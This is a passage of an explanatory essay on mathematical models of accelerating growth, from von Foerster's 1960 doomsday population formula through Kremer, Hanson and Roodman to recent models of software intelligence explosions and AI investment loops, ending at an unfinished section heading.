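The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published that forecast in the journal *Science* in 1960. Population biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group argued that humans are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against its environment, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population N, which leads to

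N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The exponent k was 0.99, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, with a growth exponent p of about 2. K was 179 billion, and t₀, the date of infinite population, was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

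The group also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the 2026 date using the same formula and the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

The world reached November 13, 2026 with about 8.3 billion people, the current figure in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). But the 1960 formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the shortfall from around 1993. The gap then widened quickly. For mid-2023,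 the formula gives about 54 billion people, but the World Bank counted 8.06 billion.

Growth had stopped accelerating long before 1993. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) dates the peak growth rate, 2.1 percent a year, to 1968, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that it came in the early 1960s. The formula implied a rate of only about 1.7 percent in 1968. Population was therefore ahead of the forecast when its growth rate began to fall, and the forecast took decades to catch up. A comparison of total population with the forecast would not have revealed a problem until about 25 years after the acceleration ended.

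### People and ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the hyperbola, using population estimates that went back a million years. He combined two assumptions. The first is that one person's use of an idea doesn't make it less available to others. So if each person has some small chance of having a useful idea, technology should improve faster when there are more people. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, population rises until most people are again living near subsistence.

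Let A be the level of technology. The assumptions become

(dA/dt)/A = gN

N = cA

where g and c are constants. Since N stays proportional to A, both have the same percentage growth rate, and

dN/dt = gN²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, so population follows a hyperbola. Hyperbolic growth requires the complete feedback loop between population and technology. If population stayed fixed while people kept having ideas at the same rate, technology would grow exponentially at the rate gN. If ideas arrived at a constant percentage rate regardless of population size, population would grow exponentially too.

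Hyperbolic growth doesn't require a strict subsistence limit. Yakovenko assumes instead that knowledge determines how fast population grows and population determines how fast knowledge grows. In his model, growth is close to exponential while the population is small and eventually becomes hyperbolic.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Those that started with more people developed technology faster and grew faster. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the world total, because it compares separate histories. But there were only a few such societies, and they also differed in many other ways, including the crops and animals available to them.

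### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who later argued for gradual progress in the debate with Yudkowsky, instead described history as a few long periods of exponential growth with rare changes to a much faster rate, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He took estimates of world output that the economist Brad De Long had built from population figures and extended them back to 2 million BC.

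Hanson calls each exponential a growth mode. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually dominates it. His simpler model adds the modes together. In his preferred model, an extra parameter controls how abruptly each mode takes over from the last.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Began to dominate | Doubling time, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
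| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years |
| No clear interpretation | none | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years |

The preferred model has an average error of 1.7 percent, while the best hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the modes, because the preferred model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. The 58-year mode in the simpler model seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

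Recent growth is a problem for the preferred model too. The model gives industry and the older economy equal weight in 2020, which implies that output should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years at that point. But by Roodman's figures, output took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson explains the jumps by supposing that a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A jump may then be hard to predict from total output, and a small sector already growing at the new rate would be a better sign. One of his candidates for such a sector is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output was then taking around a century to double.

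He also estimates that if the next mode resembled the earlier ones, it would double output every one to two and a half weeks, because each new mode grew about 145 to 250 times as fast as the one before. He suggests it might arrive within a century. The range is narrow because three past ratios happen to be similar. One of them compares growth among human hunters with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, and without that ratio the forecast rests on two transitions.

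### A model with random shocks

In 2020 David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the hyperbolic model of growth. Plagues, wars and inventions push output off any smooth curve, and their effects last because a richer world can invest more in further growth. Roodman used stochastic calculus to model this. In his model, output changes at every moment by a trend amount plus a random shock, and the trend amount can rise more than proportionally with output.

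Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people each producing $400 a year in 1990 dollars, or $1.6 billion in all. They end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. After fitting the model, he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the fitted model describes the overall course of the series well.

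In nearly every simulated history, output eventually becomes infinite, and the calculated chance that it never does is 1 in 10^69. The timing varies widely. In a smaller set of twenty simulations, output becomes infinite before 3000 BCE in one and is still finite in 5000 CE in others. The median date is 1527 for simulations that begin in 10,000 BCE and 2047 for those that begin in 2019, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way for the latter.

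That last figure assumes that the model has the right form. Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to the data before a given date, then simulating forward to see where the next real value fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the real values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. But the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile, so the industrial take-off was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four values since 1990 are all at low percentiles.

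A smooth version of his curve shows how far recent growth has fallen short. On the curve, output was growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019, while actual growth averaged less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. The curve's growth rate keeps rising, and output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level. Like von Foerster's curve in the 1980s, it still passes close to the latest total, even though actual growth is well below the rate it predicts.

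### How much the early figures can support

All these studies depend on estimates for periods when almost nobody counted people. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, as saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The poor quality of the early data was central to Ben Garfinkel's 2020 review of the case for hyperbolic growth, which found little empirical support for the claim that growth rates rose in step with the size of the economy before the Industrial Revolution.

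Using output instead of population adds little independent evidence. Before about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so researchers estimate early output mainly by multiplying population by a nearly constant income per person. De Long's series, which Hanson used, draws on the same McEvedy and Jones figures as Kremer's.

Still, very large errors would not remove the acceleration. In Yakovenko's data, population grows from 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE to 580 million in 1693, doubling about every 1,700 years on average. From 1693 to 2023, it doubles every 87 years on average. If the estimate for 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the earlier average would still be between about 1,450 and 1,950 years.

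We cannot reliably tell from the early figures how growth changed within those eleven thousand years, which is where the models differ. A single hyperbola requires the growth rate to have risen throughout, while Hanson's modes allow it to stay constant for thousands of years and then jump. Yakovenko's fit falls between the two. Growth is roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and then accelerates slowly toward a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1693 it switches to a much steeper curve with a singularity in 2030. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who likewise says that von Foerster's formula fits well only from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century.

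Adding more data points would not solve this, because there is only one world history. Successive values in the data depend on one another, and the record contains only two large accelerations, farming and industry. Extrapolating from a different starting date can also go badly wrong. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since farming began would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Charlemagne's imagined success depended on knowing that a hyperbola was the right curve to fit.

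### The demographic transition

The acceleration ended because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. As countries became richer, death rates fell first and then birth rates, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Worldwide, women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. Kremer's second assumption, N = cA, therefore no longer holds. If his first assumption still holds and population levels off, technology should grow exponentially.

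The demographic transition cannot fully explain the missing acceleration, though. In Kremer's first equation, technology improves at a rate proportional to population, which has more than doubled since 1960. The growth rate of technology should therefore have more than doubled too, even with falling birth rates. Instead, the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily over the last fifty years than Roodman's model predicts. Something must also have weakened the effect of population on the production of new ideas. Roodman mentions the possibility that useful ideas are getting harder to find, and points to the rising cost of keeping up with Moore's law.

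Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak:

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²)

Yakovenko estimates t_s as 2030 and the cutoff τ as 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola, but close to 2030 it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. On this curve, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He connects the cutoff to the length of a human life, because the characteristic time of growth never drops below 64 years.

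The fit from 1700 to 2023 is good, but the predicted decline comes from the choice of function, which makes the fall mirror the rise. That symmetry can't be tested with data from before the peak. The peak already looks too low. Rhein-Zeitung reports that the United Nations estimates today's population at 8.3 billion and expects about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. He allows that the decline might start a decade or two later than predicted, which would be a large error in a forecast of this century, though small on the scale of human history.

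Other ways of removing the singularity give quite different futures. The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed in 1996 that the yearly increase in population would peak and the total would then level off without declining. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase peaked around 2000, while his own hyperbola points to 2030. Both formulas follow a hyperbola in the distant past, so the long record before the slowdown cannot show which one describes what comes after.

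### Would AI labour restore the acceleration?

Advocates of explosive growth accept that the old feedback loop between output and population has stopped, but argue that AI could restore it. An economy cannot easily turn more output into more people once families choose to stay small. But if AI systems can do the work of people, the economy can turn output into computers that run more AI systems. Labour would then grow with output again, as it did in the Malthusian era.

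Roodman shows why this matters with an economy that has four inputs, labour, capital, skills and technology. Each starts at 1, and output is 1 a year. Over a generation, investment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

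The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this explosion by assuming that labour and technology grow at rates that don't depend on output. Roodman finds that if output can be invested in all the inputs, the economy either explodes or decays, and that under broadly plausible assumptions it usually explodes, even if ideas get harder to find. He considers AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

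The algebra backs the advocates up to a point. Let L be the quantity of AI labour, and let output be AL. If a fixed share of output pays for more AI labour, and AI labour improves technology as people did in Kremer's model, then

dL/dt = sAL

dA/dt = gAL

These equations have the same form as those Yakovenko uses for people and knowledge, and they also reach infinity in finite time. AI labour bought with output could replace the missing link if it did all the work that invention needs. If some of that work still required people, their fixed number would limit the rest.

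History provides less evidence about the other link, from labour to ideas. Since 1960, a much larger population has not produced faster growth. If the main reason is that ideas have become harder to find, AI labour must grow fast enough to offset that difficulty as well as make up for slower population growth. The long rise in growth rates before 1960 shows that growing populations once offset the difficulty, but it doesn't show that AI would do so with the harder problems that remain.

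Yakovenko offers a rival explanation of the rise itself, attributing the steep curve after 1700 to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the carbon dioxide level in the atmosphere rose linearly with population. Coal and oil fed more people, who extracted more coal and oil. This loop also produces a hyperbola, so we can't distinguish it from Kremer's explanation by the shape of the curve. The correlation doesn't rule out Kremer's account, since people needed new ideas to use the fuel. But if energy was the critical input, more AI labour would restore the acceleration only if it also led to more energy. In one of Roodman's own simulations, a growing economy uses up natural resources faster than sunlight replaces them, and explosive growth turns into collapse.

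Even if the advocates are right about AI labour, Roodman's date of 2047 would not apply, because he estimated it from an economy whose workers took about two decades to grow up. Factories can make computers in far less time, so a restored loop might run much faster than the old one, or slower if chips, energy or experiments limit it. The historical record also doesn't show whether AI would bring continuous acceleration or a single jump to a faster exponential, because Hanson's modes fit the past about as well as the hyperbola does. The record does count against treating the steady growth of the last century as permanent, since the slow growth of the farming era lasted thousands of years before industry ended it.

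## Models of AI research that improves itself on fixed compute

A feedback loop through the whole economy needs factories, power stations and chips, but a shorter loop runs through software alone. Better AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data, which make the next AI more capable or able to run on less compute, so the same chips do more research. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion describe this software loop and deliberately hold the stock of chips fixed. If progress accelerates even under that assumption, slow chip production would not prevent the acceleration.

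### From Jones's equation to a growth exponent

The models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. With A for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures duplication of effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above zero, captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

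(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. The growth rate can stay constant only if L keeps rising. When L grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of L, because L^λ and A^β then grow at the same rate. Technology therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, and this ratio is called the returns to research, r.

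Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then

L = CA

since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the familiar power law, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r = λ/β > 1. Doubling the software doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next improvement 2^β times harder. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates when λ > β.

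Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes four months, and λ = 0.6.

| β | r | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 13.9 months | 81 months |

If β = 0.5, the doubling times add up to about 60 months, at which point the model reaches a singularity, but if β = 0.8 it never reaches one. After one year, though, software has improved about ninefold in the explosive case and sixfold in the slowing one. The initial doubling time, which r does not determine, affects progress over that first year more than the difference between these two values of β does.

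### Explosions and fizzles

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is the source of his three-year estimate for takeoff. Besides the software loop, it included growing investment in chips, research on better hardware, and a long period in which AI could do only some of the work. His later models cover only software progress after full automation.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the feedback loop with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware can run two such AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them, and if the one after that needs 18, four AIs take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second doubling instead needs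 only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing by half with each doubling, efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is a requirement that exactly doubles each time.

Eth and Davidson ignore duplication of effort (setting λ = 1) when they calculate doubling times for particular values of r. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that, very roughly, with how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from software, better chips and extra spending combined. After full automation, the improvement would come from software alone and would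 start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

They think the loop is fairly likely to be explosive, but they are not confident. Their best guess for r with compute held fixed is between about 0.5 and 2, which leaves both outcomes open. They expect r to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence. At that limit r is zero, as more research can't improve the software further. They see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. On this view, the sooner AI research is fully automated, the more room for improvement remains and the more likely an explosion becomes.

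In this model, a long exponential seems unlikely because r would have to stay almost exactly at 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might nevertheless keep it there. Governments tightened restrictions when COVID cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. They might treat AI the same way, slowing it when progress became alarming and removing barriers when it seemed sluggish. They could also deliberately aim for a steady rate. Apart from such control, the best reason to expect a lasting exponential is a minimum generation time, which these equations leave out.

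### How much of the progress comes from acceleration

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add a starting speed and a ceiling to the loop. They define full automation as the point when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold. The pace of software progress rises much less. Under their median assumptions about duplication and the need for computing power, the extra researchers speed up research by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a further factor of 5.5, or about 15 in total. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that imply a software speed-up of about 10 when they were asked for a total, and 28 when they estimated each source separately. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

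For r they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that the ceiling is between 6 and 16 years away at the recent rate of AI progress, and that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero there. They then draw random values for these quantities and for the returns to parallel labour, and simulate what follows.

| AI progress, in years at the recent pace | Probability of fitting it into one year | Probability of fitting it into four months |
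|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

The years in the table count progress from all sources. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of AI progress on a fixed supply of chips requires six years' worth of software progress. If companies kept adding chips, progress would be faster.

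The loop's acceleration contributes little in the middle of the range, although these results are often read as a forecast of runaway growth. With every parameter at its median value, software initially doubles every 11 days, compared with every three months in the recent past, as Davidson and Houlden assume. The doubling time falls to a little under 10 days after eight doublings, by which point r has dropped below 1, and then lengthens to about a month by the end of the year. The table below compares this run with others that use the same equations and median values, apart from the changes shown.

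| Initial speed-up | Initial r | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent years of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 26 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 8 | pace never changes | 32 | 4 |

Progress can speed up greatly without a runaway loop. In the first year, a steady exponential at the initial pace produces more progress than the median "explosion", and a fizzle that starts at eight times the recent pace produces more than an explosion that starts at twice the recent pace. With r = 0.7, the first year still contains more than three years' worth of software progress, and at the end of that year software is still improving slightly faster than it did before automation. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, along with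 many of the dangers of an explosion.

The ceiling strongly affects this model's results. If r stayed at 1.2, the median run would reach infinity after 11 months. Yet the ceiling is probably the least certain input. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden start with the computation a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, about 10^24 operations. They suppose that the first AI to automate research needs 10^28, so matching the brain would be a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency, give or take a factor of a hundred. They then multiply this gain by between 10^4 and 10^10 to account for ways of improving on the brain. For example, a brain receives very little data for its number of connections, and a human expert spends most of a lifetime on things other than AI research. They acknowledge that some of these factors may overlap, and the total far exceeds any measured efficiency gain. The largest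 they could find was a hundredfold improvement over three years in training models at the level of GPT-2.

The starting point is also artificial, because full automation won't arrive all at once. Before then, slightly weaker AI will have sped up research and used up some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden therefore also simulate a version in which AI's contribution begins at 10 percent and grows over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes, but the chance of fitting in ten rises from about 17 to 32 percent. The increase may come more from the changed inputs than from the gradual start. This version begins earlier, when software is further from its ceiling, so they raise the median r to 1.7 and move the ceiling three years further away.

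Both exercises measure progress partly by the number of AI workers. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. But nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth. Ho and Whitfill, in an article for Epoch AI, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also make itself more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure that such models err on the low side. Greater intelligence might be worth far more than extra copies, but intelligence may also have grown more slowly than effective compute, which would imply a lower r.

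### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection is that researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, which use chips. If the number of AI researchers rises 900-fold while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has 1/900 as much computing power to test ideas. How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function, F(L, K), which gives the effective amount of research from labour L and experimental computing power K. F(L, K) replaces L in Jones's equation. Suppose L and K both start at 1, and L rises while K stays fixed.

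| Production function | Effective research with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| (L + K)/2 | 450 | unlimited |
| √(LK) | 30 | unlimited |
| (½L^(−0.1) + ½K^(−0.1))^(−10) | 17 | 1,024 |
| 2LK/(L + K) | 2 | 2 |
| smaller of L and K | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, labour and computing power are perfect substitutes, so a laboratory with enough researchers could do without experiments. In the bottom row they are perfect complements, like drivers and taxis, and extra researchers achieve nothing. In the last three rows, research cannot rise above a fixed multiple of K however much labour there is. Ho and Whitfill conclude that once research reaches such a limit, it no longer grows with A, so no value of λ/β can sustain an explosion. The exponent in Jones's equation falls back to 1 − β, and growth becomes slower than exponential.

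The third row shows why this doesn't settle how large the speed-up would be. Its limit eventually stops the loop, but 900 times the labour still produces 17 times as much research, and research could grow another sixtyfold before reaching the limit. Someone could accept that compute is a bottleneck in the long run and still expect several years of very fast progress.

The square-root function in the second row belongs to the Cobb-Douglas family, in which F = L^α K^(1−α). Davidson and Houlden use this form with α = 0.5. More labour always helps, but with diminishing returns, and r becomes αλ/β. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last instead of 7 percent less time. Ho and Whitfill put the share of compute at about two thirds, which would reduce r to about a third of λ/β.

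Eth and Davidson reply that experiments get cheaper as software improves. If a better algorithm lets a laptop train a model as capable as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments at that level. In the production function, K then rises in proportion to A on the same chips. If L and K both grow with A, so does F in every row of the table, and the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β.

That reply works only if small experiments are informative. Some methods behave differently in very large models, and if each test takes most of a company's chips, the number of tests it can run stays fixed however efficient the software becomes. According to Ho and Whitfill, a statistical study can find that labour and compute are substitutes or strong complements depending only on whether it assumes that experiments must be this large. In favour of small experiments, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI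 accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research with plenty of time could also remove bugs before a run, stop uninformative runs early, and concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as prompting and scaffolding.

Davidson and Houlden point out that software has improved quickly even though the number of full-scale experiments companies can run has not risen. Companies have bought far more chips, but they have used them to train far larger models. However, each increase in hardware scale also let researchers try easy improvements that had not been possible before. On fixed chips, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, so β might be higher than the historical record suggests. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to say which is larger.

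In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that if this company would make far less progress than today's leaders, a company with many more researchers who think much faster should make far more. The argument is useful against the view that only computing power matters. But if labour and computing power are complements, cutting labour can slow research much more than adding labour speeds it up. For example, if research output is 2LK/(L + K), where L is labour, K is computing power and the two start equal, cutting labour 900-fold reduces research about 450-fold, while raising it 900-fold only doubles research. It would not be a coincidence if today's companies were near the point where extra labour stops helping,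 because a company that needs both inputs has a reason to buy them in balance.

Jones's equation has a related weakness even without compute, because it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With λ = 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a million makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, and infinitely many researchers would make it infinitely fast. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could achieve unlimited progress in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to finish. Economists fitted the equation to economies in which research effort and productivity grew by a few percent a year. Extending it to a sudden 900-fold increase in labour goes far beyond that evidence. Davidson and Houlden's results depend heavily on the initial speed-up, which relies on such an extension.

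### Training takes time

Training adds to the generation time, and the largest runs last for months. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If training takes two months and researchers then make it 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the next model. In a race, a laboratory would have a strong incentive to shorten training, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

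Davidson and Houlden include this trade in a variant of their model. Each time software progress doubles in speed, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. They roughly estimate that during an explosion, software normally has to double five times for progress to double in speed, so in this variant it has to double six times. Progress accelerates more slowly, but it also slows down more gradually later, because a laboratory can return to longer training runs. The probabilities in the results change by at most two percentage points.

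The variant only changes how the pace evolves after the initial speed-up. They say that their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for training time. That allowance must be large, because in the median case software doubles every 11 days from the start, so a two-month training run would last longer than five doublings. Waiting for training would hold the early pace well below eight times the recent rate, unless training runs were already much shorter by then or most of the gains came from changes that don't require a new model.

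### Lossy self-improvement

All these calculations start from AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that AI will improve itself as smoothly as they imply. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development. But he expects friction to waste a growing share of the effort as agents and chips are added, and he thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

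Much of Lambert's case concerns which work AI can take over. Agents are already good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without making any of them worse, and a lower test error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert recalls that "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best researchers soon, because those researchers' main skills are intuition and managing complexity.

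Lambert also expects steeply diminishing returns from agents that work in parallel. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, and a few people can direct 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a tenth of AI research depends on human judgement and the rest becomes 900 times as fast, the total speed-up is just under ten. He also expects organisational friction, because people will still decide which projects receive billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but that it makes a fully isolated loop less likely.

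In the models, similar agents mean a low λ, and the growing complexity of research means a high β. Davidson and Houlden already allow for both, so the disagreement is about how large these effects are. The dependence on human supervision, by contrast, disappears by definition once AI can do every research task, including deciding what to try next. It is therefore an argument against the arrival of full automation, not against what would follow. Before full automation, research could still speed up by a large but limited amount, such as the factor of ten in the example.

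Lambert's prediction of linear progress is harder to classify because he doesn't specify a scale. If he means linear on a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess, he is predicting a long period of exponential growth. If he means linear growth in efficiency itself, p would have to be close to zero, and each doubling of efficiency would take about twice as long as the one before.

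## Models and figures for compounding investment

In practice no AI company works with a fixed stock of chips. Developers sell access to their models and raise money from investors, then spend much of the proceeds on more computing power to train and run better models, which bring in more money. This investment loop does not need AI that can do research, because human engineers can keep it going as long as the money lasts. Whether it accelerates depends on how much extra revenue a developer earns from extra computing power.

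### Kurzweil's two exponentials

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) makes investment central to his theory of technological progress. He argues that people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and that this adds "a second level of exponential growth" to the progress that already comes from using each generation of technology to help design the next.

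His equations start with V, the computing power that a dollar buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, so W grows exponentially. He then adds N, total spending on computing, which he assumes also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = kNW

The percentage growth rate of W is now kN. Since N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and W follows a double exponential.

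Kurzweil supports this with data on 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines span five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so the trend had continued through four changes of technology. That partly answers Solomonoff's worry that nobody could be sure of the next change.

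This acceleration is much gentler than the term "double exponential" suggests. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the data gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000, 10 or 11 months in 2026 and just over four months in 2100. Over any single decade, the curve is very hard to distinguish from a plain exponential.

Kurzweil describes a feedback loop in which better computers attract more spending, but his equations leave it out. Spending, N, grows at a fixed rate however good computers become. If it rose in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², whose solution is a hyperbola. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, notes that W² leads to a singularity but does not connect W² with spending. Kurzweil's preference for the double exponential therefore depends partly on assuming that investment grows independently of progress in computing.

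### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known recent case for the investment loop in his February 2025 post *Three Observations*. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

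Suppose intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase in resources adds one point. If a developer starts with a budget of $1 billion, the next three points require budgets of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. A developer that adds $1 billion to its budget each year gains its first point after nine years and its second after another ninety. To gain points at a steady pace, it has to multiply its budget by a constant factor every year, so exponentially rising spending produces only linear progress on this scale.

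Falling costs relax this requirement. If a dollar buys ten times as much each year, a developer with a flat budget still gains a point a year. But Altman's figure is for the price of using a model, and the cost of training a new one need not fall at the same rate. His example also implies a faster fall than his tenfold rule. He says that the price per token, the unit of text in which companies charge for AI, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is roughly 30- to 55-fold a year. The example compares only two products, so it is a poor basis for a general rate.

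Lower prices also make it harder to fund each step of AI development with revenue from the previous one. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold, a developer earns more from it only if customers buy more than ten times as much. Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use, but if use doesn't grow that much, the developer must earn its money from newer and better models.

### When the loop gives an exponential

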